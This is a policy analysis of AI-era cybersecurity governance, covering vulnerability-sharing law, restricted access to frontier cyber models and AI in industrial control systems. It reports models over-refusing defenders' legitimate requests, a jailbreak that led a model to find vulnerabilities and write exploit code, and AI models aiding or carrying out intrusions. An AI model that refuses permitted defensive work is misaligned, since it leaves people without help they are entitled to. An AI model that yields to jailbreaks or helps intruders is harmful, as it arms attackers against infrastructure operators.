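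The law's ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. In early December 2026 the law was in force and due to expire on 11 December.

Most of Congress seems to want a longer extension. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long-term renewal only if it also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint concerns past conduct by the agency CISA, which is separate from the law with the same initials. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the bill's negotiators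 to keep the House extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). They argued that AI has made fast sharing more important, and that companies share faster when they are sure of their legal position.

The lapses seem to have done less harm than this suggests. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Existing members of a sharing group have the contracts, lawyers and habits to keep sharing through a six-week gap. But Gold Eagle depends on companies that have never sent the government a vulnerability report, and these are the most likely to hesitate.

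Daniel wants Congress to renew the law as it stands for a few years and use the time to update it for AI, for example by defining distillation attacks. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 20 November that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. Renewing the law unchanged would therefore remove the deadline but leave some of that uncertainty about liability.

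### China's rule on reporting to the state

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Its rules also forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

In December 2021, the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging library used by programs around the world. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw and told Log4j's maintainers, which was the right step by the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure.

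Such a duty gives officials a nearly complete view of the flaws in products sold in China and lets them warn infrastructure operators early. Gold Eagle can't get as complete a view while participation is voluntary. But companies can rarely write and test a patch within two days, so the Chinese state usually learns of a flaw while every user is still exposed. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. That service could use the flaws to break into foreign networks.

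The American system has this conflict too. The June order tells the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA also breaks into foreign systems. The US government has long had a process for deciding which flaws it keeps secret. But an American company can report a flaw directly to the software's maker and never tell the government. The EU's new reporting duty lies between the two systems, because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

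An American reporting duty would send Gold Eagle more reports when the system already has a backlog. It would also add more unpatched flaws to the central store. Requiring reports only after a patch exists would avoid most of the danger and still help officials tell operators what to install first.

### When hurried patching may cause the damage

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

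One suspected factor in a week of large tech outages was the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes an "avalanche" of patches and sleepless nights for IT staff. The link is best supported for the NSA, whose outage the director of national intelligence attributed to such patching. It is weaker for the other outages. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that the FAA's systems are ancient and need an upgrade anyway. Several large outages can also happen in one week by chance, and people notice the later ones more because of the first.

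The danger of hurried patching is real whatever caused these outages. Suppose that an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping the utility's billing system, at a cost of £500,000, and that two days of testing would cut the chance to 0.2%. Testing lowers the expected loss from £10,000 to £1,000. If a successful attack would cost £2 million, the utility should test first as long as the chance of such an attack in those two days is below

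£9,000 ÷ £2,000,000 = 0.45%.

A flaw that attackers are already scanning for in internet-facing servers probably exceeds that threshold and justifies installing the patch at once, while one that nobody is known to have exploited probably doesn't. This is another reason to rank flaws, because if the utility had to install every patch within hours, it would repeatedly risk an outage, mostly for flaws that no attacker would have used.

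The utility can also install the patch on a few machines first and keep the old version ready to restore. While it tests the patch, it can disconnect the vulnerable server from the internet, which is often quicker and safer than either patching or waiting.

### When there is no quick patch

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can write a patch before the flaw becomes public. That assumption fails for some findings that AI produced in late 2026 about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

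Both ends of an encrypted connection must use the same method. If a waterworks replaces a weak method, the change does no good until its controllers, suppliers and bank support the new one too. A full change takes years, and some old controllers have to be replaced because they can't run a new method. The new method also doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, which the attacker can read once the old method is broken.

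On 30 November Anthropic published papers by one of its models on lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of outside cryptographers read them and found that the main attack does not break the American standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the more worrying findings, which concern cryptography in use today, so outsiders can't assess them as they did the papers. These unpublished findings prompted an NSA warning, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

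On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the situation in some ways to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA has since disputed such accounts, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

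In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, objected to slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers pause and a Chinese laboratory finds the same weakness a year later, defenders will have lost a year they could have spent learning which methods to abandon and testing replacements.

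The case for a pause is that each new attack is another secret that a thief or a careless employee could release, and the world can't yet act on most of them. Even a year's delay would be valuable if organisations used it to replace their encryption. But they are more likely to do that if they know which methods are vulnerable, and a pause makes this harder to find out. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret.

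Goldwasser's argument seems stronger on the research, though it doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack. Researchers can tell the public that a method is unsafe without releasing the details, and let a few independent cryptographers check the proof in confidence. The waterworks only needs to know which equipment to replace and by when.

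## Who should have access to the most capable models

Anthropic and OpenAI have limited who can see their cryptographic findings. Since spring 2026 they have also limited who can use their strongest models, because criminals can use such models to find the same flaws that software makers do.

The argument for giving selected defenders a new model first has four premises:

1. The model finds serious flaws that people and older tools have missed.
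2. Attackers will soon have a similar model.
3. Selected defenders can repair many of the flaws before then.
4. The restriction on the model holds for that long.

The second and third premises are in tension. If attackers are a month behind rather than a year, early access is more urgent but achieves less, because defenders have less time to make repairs.

### Vetted users at Anthropic and OpenAI

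On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and said it would later charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

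In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first group had included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. New partners had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a waterworks that serves one mid-sized city would affect far fewer. The company that makes the waterworks' controllers might qualify, and would probably make better use of the model because it has the controllers' code and can fix it.

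OpenAI instead sold GPT-5.5 widely, with fewer automatic refusals for defenders it had vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes this scheme, which is based on identity and trust. It covers most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with still fewer restrictions, for organisations that secure critical infrastructure.

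Anthropic moved towards this approach on 9 June, when it released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small number of Glasswing partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

Model refusals can hurt defenders, because investigating a break-in involves reading malicious code and asking how it works. Five US senators described one such case in a letter of 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many requests.

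### How much time the restriction bought

The first premise is well supported. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Rivals caught up faster than Anthropic expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that OpenAI's May model performed roughly as well as Mythos on tests of cyberattack skills. OpenAI also restricted access to that model, so it gave attackers little direct help. Open models matter more, because nobody vets the people who download them. If they trail the leaders by six to eight months, as CyberScoop reported,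 they would match Mythos Preview between October and December 2026. Chinese developers may have been quicker. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that by the start of July a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests.

The third premise is the weakest because of the patching backlog, and in June Anthropic itself named checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. Suppose defenders repair a share r of the remaining flaws each month. After T months they have repaired

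1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

of the original flaws. At 10% a month, that is 27% after three months and 47% after six. At 20% a month, it is 49% after three. Doubling the speed of repair therefore achieves about as much as doubling the head start, and a developer can pay for faster repairs more easily than it can slow down its rivals. Anthropic's launch package included $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, a twenty-fifth of what it offered in credits, though partners can also spend credits on drafting patches.

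The restriction mostly held, apart from the unauthorised access through a contractor in April. Anthropic also limited access to later versions, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.1 as available only to "a small set of vetted organizations". However, Anthropic can only restrict its own models.

This record supports a few months of early access for organisations that can repair widely used software. It provides much weaker support for denying other defenders access for a year, by which time attackers may have an open model that is nearly as good.

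### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns matters other than access, including the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, defending government networks, hiring security specialists, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". That could help the water utility, though the order provides no new money.

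Section 3 deals with new models. In the text published by the White House, the process works like this:

1. Officials from the NSA, CISA and other agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
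3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

An earlier draft of the order requested 90 days for the government's review, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Even a 30-day review delays defenders, because partners get access only after it ends. If a rival is three months behind, the review takes up a third of the time defenders could have spent making repairs before the rival caught up.

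There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified. A developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and publishing them might reveal what American intelligence agencies consider possible. The drawback is that developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know.

The whole process is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence. That wording leaves the government free to use other laws, which it did ten days later.

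### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Soon after Fable 5's release on 9 June, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

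The companies that had just begun using the models for security work lost access to them without warning, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including China's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

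- how much they add to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how easily someone can turn them into a real attack
- how easily others can find the technique.

The first point is the right place to start, and Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score close to zero on it. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its account. There may have been other reasons for the directive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a disputed claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Officials had also tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

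Some kind of pause was defensible. Three days after the release, officials had a report that the safeguards had failed to block one of the tasks they were meant to prevent, and a pause is easier to undo than an attack. But nationality was a poor basis for the pause, because the directive as written would have let an American criminal keep access while taking the model away from an engineer at a French waterworks.

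On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

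OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal directive. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI said that only government-approved customers would get the model at first (AP, 2026). The company said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (Stratfor, *Laissez-Faire Licensing*). The limits ended in early July. A White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That is true under section 3, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best products for 18 days and had little reason to test whether it could release the model without approval.

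### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace these improvised decisions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the White House presented the framework on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House chose not to publish the framework.

Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited use of it. Without that limit, a developer could use a dangerous model internally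 while officials were still testing it.

Even participants in the Trump AI framework do not have a copy of it. They could not photograph the document, and by September they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Companies still did not know how to start a review or who would see their models. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting harm caused by a model before its release, such as July's break-in at Hugging Face. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

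OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first obvious candidate for review. OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. The company slowed the release to add safety tests. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Wider access was to follow within days, with the strongest cyber abilities reserved for trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This looks much like the staged release the order describes, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't judge how much it contributed to OpenAI's approach.

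The framework leaves out open models. Nolan reports that some people argue this could hurt the companies that make them, because customers may come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. The exclusion also spares those companies a review. It is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model, whereas a company can switch off a closed one within hours, as Anthropic did. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open models. Including them would still not have brought in Chinese developers, since the scheme depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

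### Allies that depend on American models

The June directive, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), lists Mythos 5.1 as limited to American organisations in September. If that is right, foreign operators that had joined Glasswing before the suspension could not use the newest Mythos model three months after it.

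The security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and committed to working with industry on "timely access to frontier models" for cybersecurity, according to their joint statement, Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They also discussed which features of a model might call for more government scrutiny. The United States signed the statement, so allies can cite it in the next dispute. But it sets no deadline and does not say what happens if Washington suspends a model again. It was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners under the American framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

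Britain has responded mainly by testing models and sharing what it learns. After its AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos in April, the technology minister Liz Kendall said that many other countries wanted to learn from the work. She also stressed Britain's close relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Britain made an agreement with Australia on AI security risks in May (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, 2026). It also has a broader technology partnership with Japan (UK government, *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*).

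Testing lets these governments assess a model's dangers for themselves, and it gives developers a reason to show them models early. The British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it could not keep the model running in British hospitals after 12 June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the directive shows how much control Washington can have over any AI company that opens its capabilities to the public.

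The five senators fear that allies will turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to deploy, and an article in War on the Rocks makes the same argument. The senators note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise reflects investors' expectations, but evidence that customers switched is harder to find. The company that used a Chinese model to investigate its break-in did so because other models refused its requests, so more predictable export rules would not have helped it. Still, a hospital that has lost access to a model once has good reason to keep an open model in reserve.

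### Choosing the recipients

Any restriction on access favours some organisations over others, whoever chooses them. Anthropic's first partners included Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which supply it with computing power. There was a good security reason to include them, because they also maintain software that much of the world uses, but competitors without access had to wait.

Government control over access carries a further risk. Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, warns in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that vague criteria could let officials punish "companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". The Pentagon had declared Claude a supply-chain risk three months before the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models, so Anthropic was already in such a conflict. No public evidence shows that the suspension was retaliation, but without a published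 standard to judge it against, the government can't easily show that it wasn't.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued in June that restricting access to the best American models departs from the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Wider release would also spare officials from choosing who gets access. However, it would give attackers the model on the same day as the browser maker, which can do a lot with even a two-month head start.

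Publishing the rules for choosing partners would be a better remedy, and it is possible even if the tests stay classified. Sensible criteria would include how many people depend on an applicant's software, whether the applicant can repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep its access secure. The senators asked for similar openness about restrictions, including notice, deadlines for decisions, and a chance for companies to respond with technical evidence. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but it also wants the process to be transparent and set out in law.

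A place on the first list would do little for the water utility, because it can't see its controllers' code and its three-person security team has no time to check hundreds of findings. The utility would benefit more if the controllers' maker had early access on condition that it sent patches to its customers. Once the head start ends, the utility needs a model that will answer its questions about a suspicious file at any hour. A small team should be able to complete the vetting for that access in an afternoon, well before it needs the model's help.

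## How industrial firms secure and use AI

When the maker of a water utility's controllers releases a patch, the utility has to install it on equipment that is pumping water, which is harder than updating an office computer. The same difficulties limit what the utility can safely do with AI.

Industrial equipment lasts for decades. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the August warning about AI-written attack scripts, lists the S7-200 among the targeted controllers, though Siemens launched its successor in 2009. The security company Nozomi Networks notes in *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* that many of the protocols industrial machines use to exchange readings and commands are even older. The protocols' designers assumed that anyone who could reach a controller had permission to use it, so some controllers obey any correctly written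 command, whoever sends it.

Stopping equipment to install patches is expensive. If a factory loses £50,000 for every hour it is stopped and a patch takes four hours, patching every month costs £2.4 million a year. Installing the same patches during the annual maintenance stop costs almost nothing extra, but leaves known flaws unfixed for up to a year.

A wrong command can also injure people, sometimes permanently. The NSA and its partners warn that an intruder could tamper with emergency shutdown systems or safety interlocks, such as one that keeps a machine from starting while its guard is open.

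Other manufacturers share these weaknesses with Siemens. TechInformed reports that an April advisory blamed Iranian-affiliated attackers for a campaign whose targets included controllers from Rockwell Automation, an American competitor.

Responsibility for the equipment is split. Makers such as Siemens and Schneider Electric design it and write the patches, while operators such as the water utility decide when to install them. Often there is also an integrator, a contractor that sets the system up and may keep remote access to it. The NSA advisory warns that owners may not realise this access leaves their controllers exposed. Some large companies are both makers and operators. Siemens, for example, runs its own factories, so it also bears the cost of stopping a production line.

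### The joint principles of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries addressed operators directly in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document is voluntary and sets out four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators learn how models fail, and train staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor.
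2. **Consider whether AI suits the task.** They ask whether an established tool would do the job, and find out what AI their suppliers have already built into the equipment.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** They decide who is responsible for the system and test it away from live equipment first.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** They keep people involved in important decisions and make sure the plant can run without the AI.

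The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from machinery at the bottom to business systems at the top.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small models that spot unusual readings |
| 2 | Control screens for one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
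| 3 | Site-wide systems | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, analysis of plant data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. Because language models can invent plausible answers, the agencies say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are less strict about AI that controls equipment directly, advising operators to limit it unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

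Under the principles, operators should also get contracts from suppliers that disclose any AI features, let the operator switch them off, and state whether the supplier may train models on the plant's data. They should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. This matters more as equipment makers add AI to their products. At the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, Siemens announced new AI and security functions for Industrial Edge, its platform for running software close to machines, according to DailyCADCAM's *Siemens Industrial Edge Ecosystem Strengthens Data, AI Integration* (2026).

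### Zones, conduits and security levels

Many industrial firms already organise their security around IEC 62443, a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission with separate parts for makers, integrators and operators. It tells an operator to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to identify the conduits, the connections that carry data between zones. The operator then gives each zone a target security level, according to the attacker it should withstand:

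- Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems.
- Level 4 covers sophisticated attacks by highly motivated people with extensive resources and the same specialist knowledge.

The security levels in IEC 62443 are unrelated to RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, although both use the abbreviation "SL". The standard distinguishes between the level an operator wants, the level a product can support and the level the plant actually reaches. For example, a controller capable of level 3 offers little protection if nobody has set its password.

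The joint principles help operators decide what an AI system may do, and the IEC 62443 standard helps them decide where to put the system and how well to protect its connections. A model that can send commands to a pump, and any cloud service it runs on, need protection as strong as the pump controller's, but a model that only receives data can sit in a less protected zone.

AI makes the standard's distinction between levels 2 and 3 harder to apply, because it depends partly on whether the attacker understands industrial systems. At Monterrey, Claude supplied much of that knowledge to an intruder who seems to have lacked it, and the NSA advisory describes AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts. An operator that chose level 2 because only ordinary criminals were likely to attack it should reconsider that choice.

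IEC 62443 also deals with attacks, but a model can give bad advice without being attacked. A plant could meet every requirement in the standard and still replace the wrong part because its model was out of date. CISA and its partners say international AI standards are mostly aimed at office systems, and that AI may not meet industry's strict safety standards.

### A model that advises but cannot command

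Suppose a power company wants AI to predict faults in a gas turbine. The joint principles contain a similar invented case, in which a model warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator there counts the project a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The power company could set up its own system like this:

1. Sensors measure the turbine's vibration, temperature and speed. A separate safety system shuts the turbine down if it spins too fast, without consulting the model.
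2. A historian, a database of past readings, stores the measurements inside the plant.
3. A one-way link copies them to the business network. The strictest kind, a data diode, has a transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the other and no physical path back.
4. The model compares the readings with past patterns and warns that a bearing may fail within 30 days.
5. An engineer checks the bearing with a hand-held vibration meter and, if the warning looks right, schedules a repair.

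Under IEC 62443, the turbine's controls, its safety system and the model are in three separate zones, and the diode is a conduit that carries data in only one direction. An attacker who takes over the model, by prompt injection or by breaking into its supplier, cannot use the link to send the turbine a command.

With 30 days' warning, waiting a day for an engineer to decide hardly matters. Leaving the decision to an engineer also makes false alarms much cheaper. Suppose the turbine develops a serious fault once in five years, a failure costs £1 million, and the model raises a false alarm every 100 days on average. That is about 18 false alarms for each real fault. If each leads to a £2,000 inspection, they cost £36,000. If the model could stop the turbine by itself, at £100,000 a time, they would cost £1.8 million, more than the failure itself.

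The company gives up some useful functions in return. The model can't reduce the turbine's load to slow the wear on a bearing, and it can't retrieve more detailed data. Ten vibration sensors that each take 20,000 two-byte readings a second produce about 35 gigabytes a day, so the plant may send only summaries, in which case an engineer who wants the full readings has to fetch them from the plant. The receiver can't report missing data, so the sender has to number its messages and repeat them. The turbine's maker can't use the link to adjust the controls remotely. If the company opens a second connection for that purpose, an attacker can use it too.

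A one-way link doesn't protect data after it leaves the plant. The attackers in the Siemens campaign read data from controllers to learn how a site works, probably to prepare to disrupt it later, so turbine readings also need protection on the business side. The link also doesn't ensure that the model's advice is correct, since the model depends on its sensors and may need retraining after an overhaul. The company should therefore continue its regular inspections, which also keep its engineers in practice.

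This trade-off is worthwhile for predicting faults. A smaller operator that can't afford a diode could use a firewall that lets the plant send data out but blocks incoming connections. However, a configuration mistake could let connections in through a firewall, which can't happen with a diode.

### How makers deal with flaws in their products

A flaw that became public in October 2026 took much the same route as the invented flaw in the email library. It was in a decoder for Brotli, a compression format from Google, and let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. Node.js, a widely used tool for running programs, includes the decoder and released a fix on 21 October. A week later, Siemens told its customers it knew of the problem. According to *Siemens Updates Industrial Automation Software Products* (gHale, 2026), the company had an update for affected industrial automation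 software by 19 November, within 29 days of the Node.js fix.

Siemens could act faster on another flaw that autumn. Attackers were using it to make Siemens Software Center, which runs on ordinary computers, load a malicious file in place of a legitimate one. Siemens says that it fixed the flaw and published a notice on 15 October, and that existing copies update themselves the next time they start. It also says it knows of no breach of its own systems. Controllers can't usually update this way, because a restart at the wrong moment could stop a production line.

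Operators also have many security notices to read. Siemens published 17 in October's monthly round, and Schneider Electric and Rockwell published theirs at the same time (Kovacs, 2026, *ICS Patch Tuesday*). A high count doesn't mean that a company's products are worse, since a maker that searches harder finds more flaws. To make the notices more useful, Siemens pressed for a change to public vulnerability records. Since April 2026, a company has been able to add its own information to the record of a flaw in someone else's software library. It could, for example, explain that its controller contains the library but never uses the faulty part, which would spare a water utility an unnecessary shutdown.

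Outside researchers find some of these flaws. Schneider Electric promises in its *Vulnerability Policy* not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules, including one against harming operators by breaking into installed products. That rule becomes more important when researchers use AI agents, which may test a controller without detecting that it runs a real pump. Schneider has also extended a joint security laboratory with the French research organisation CEA (2026) for three years. The laboratory's work covers equipment from design to use, and Schneider says one aim is to ensure that the software in its products is genuine and unaltered.

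### Searching for flaws with AI

Hitachi has been unusually open for a large industrial firm about using a frontier model on its own products. It joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June to check the software it builds for infrastructure, including energy systems (Hitachi, 2026). Eight weeks later, it reported that it had used Mythos Preview in more than 100 cases and found potentially severe vulnerabilities that its existing tools had missed (Hitachi, 2026). It said that threat modelling (working out how someone could attack a system) took a few hours instead of several weeks for programs with millions of lines of code. The model also wrote code to demonstrate each suspected flaw, which reduced the time developers spent on false reports.

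These claims are plausible because they resemble what Anthropic and the British government found in their own trials. But Hitachi gave no figures for flaws, false alarms or patches, and it has commercial reasons to sound positive, because it has a wider partnership with Anthropic and plans to use what it learned in HMAX, its range of AI products for infrastructure operators. Hiroaki Koiwa, who heads Hitachi's cyber centre, said that "human expertise remains essential for final assessments and risk decisions".

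Nozomi, which sells industrial cybersecurity, argues that finding flaws in industrial equipment often requires the physical device and an understanding of what it controls. This gives the equipment's maker an advantage, since it has the device and the engineers who designed it, as well as the code.

In mid-2026 the consultancy Dialectica complained that six other makers, including Siemens, Schneider Electric and ABB, had published no direct statement about Mythos. Silence is weak evidence that a company is doing nothing, and announcing a search for vulnerabilities before patches are ready may attract attackers. But customers can't plan around work they don't know about. Once the patches are out, a maker could safely say which product lines it has searched.

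### What Siemens asks of itself and its suppliers

Siemens is moving its own systems to "zero trust", an approach in which software checks every request for access instead of trusting anything already on the internal network. Siemens says this covered 62% of its relevant applications in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 16% a year earlier. Siemens decides which applications count as relevant, so the figure is a better measure of progress than of how safe the company is. The same kind of access check limited what the invoice agent could do.

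Siemens also makes security demands on its suppliers. *Case study 5*, from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, describes a plan to put security terms into all purchasing contracts, starting with 300 pilot suppliers and including certification by outsiders. In its report for fiscal 2023, Siemens said that checking compliance took significant effort because it has so many suppliers. Siemens has also warned customers about malicious code from outside sources. Nine packages on NuGet, a site where programmers share code, contained logic bombs, hidden code that stays inactive until a certain date or event.

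Siemens also sells a security service that collects data from an energy company's office and industrial systems and sends it to a Siemens team that sorts the alarms. The promotional text, reposted by Design & Reuse, advertises "up to 90 percent faster defense against cyber threats". That figure is the best case, so a buyer should ask about the typical result. The buyer should also ask whether Siemens needs access to the plant's network or only a copy of its data.

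### The case for a single set of rules

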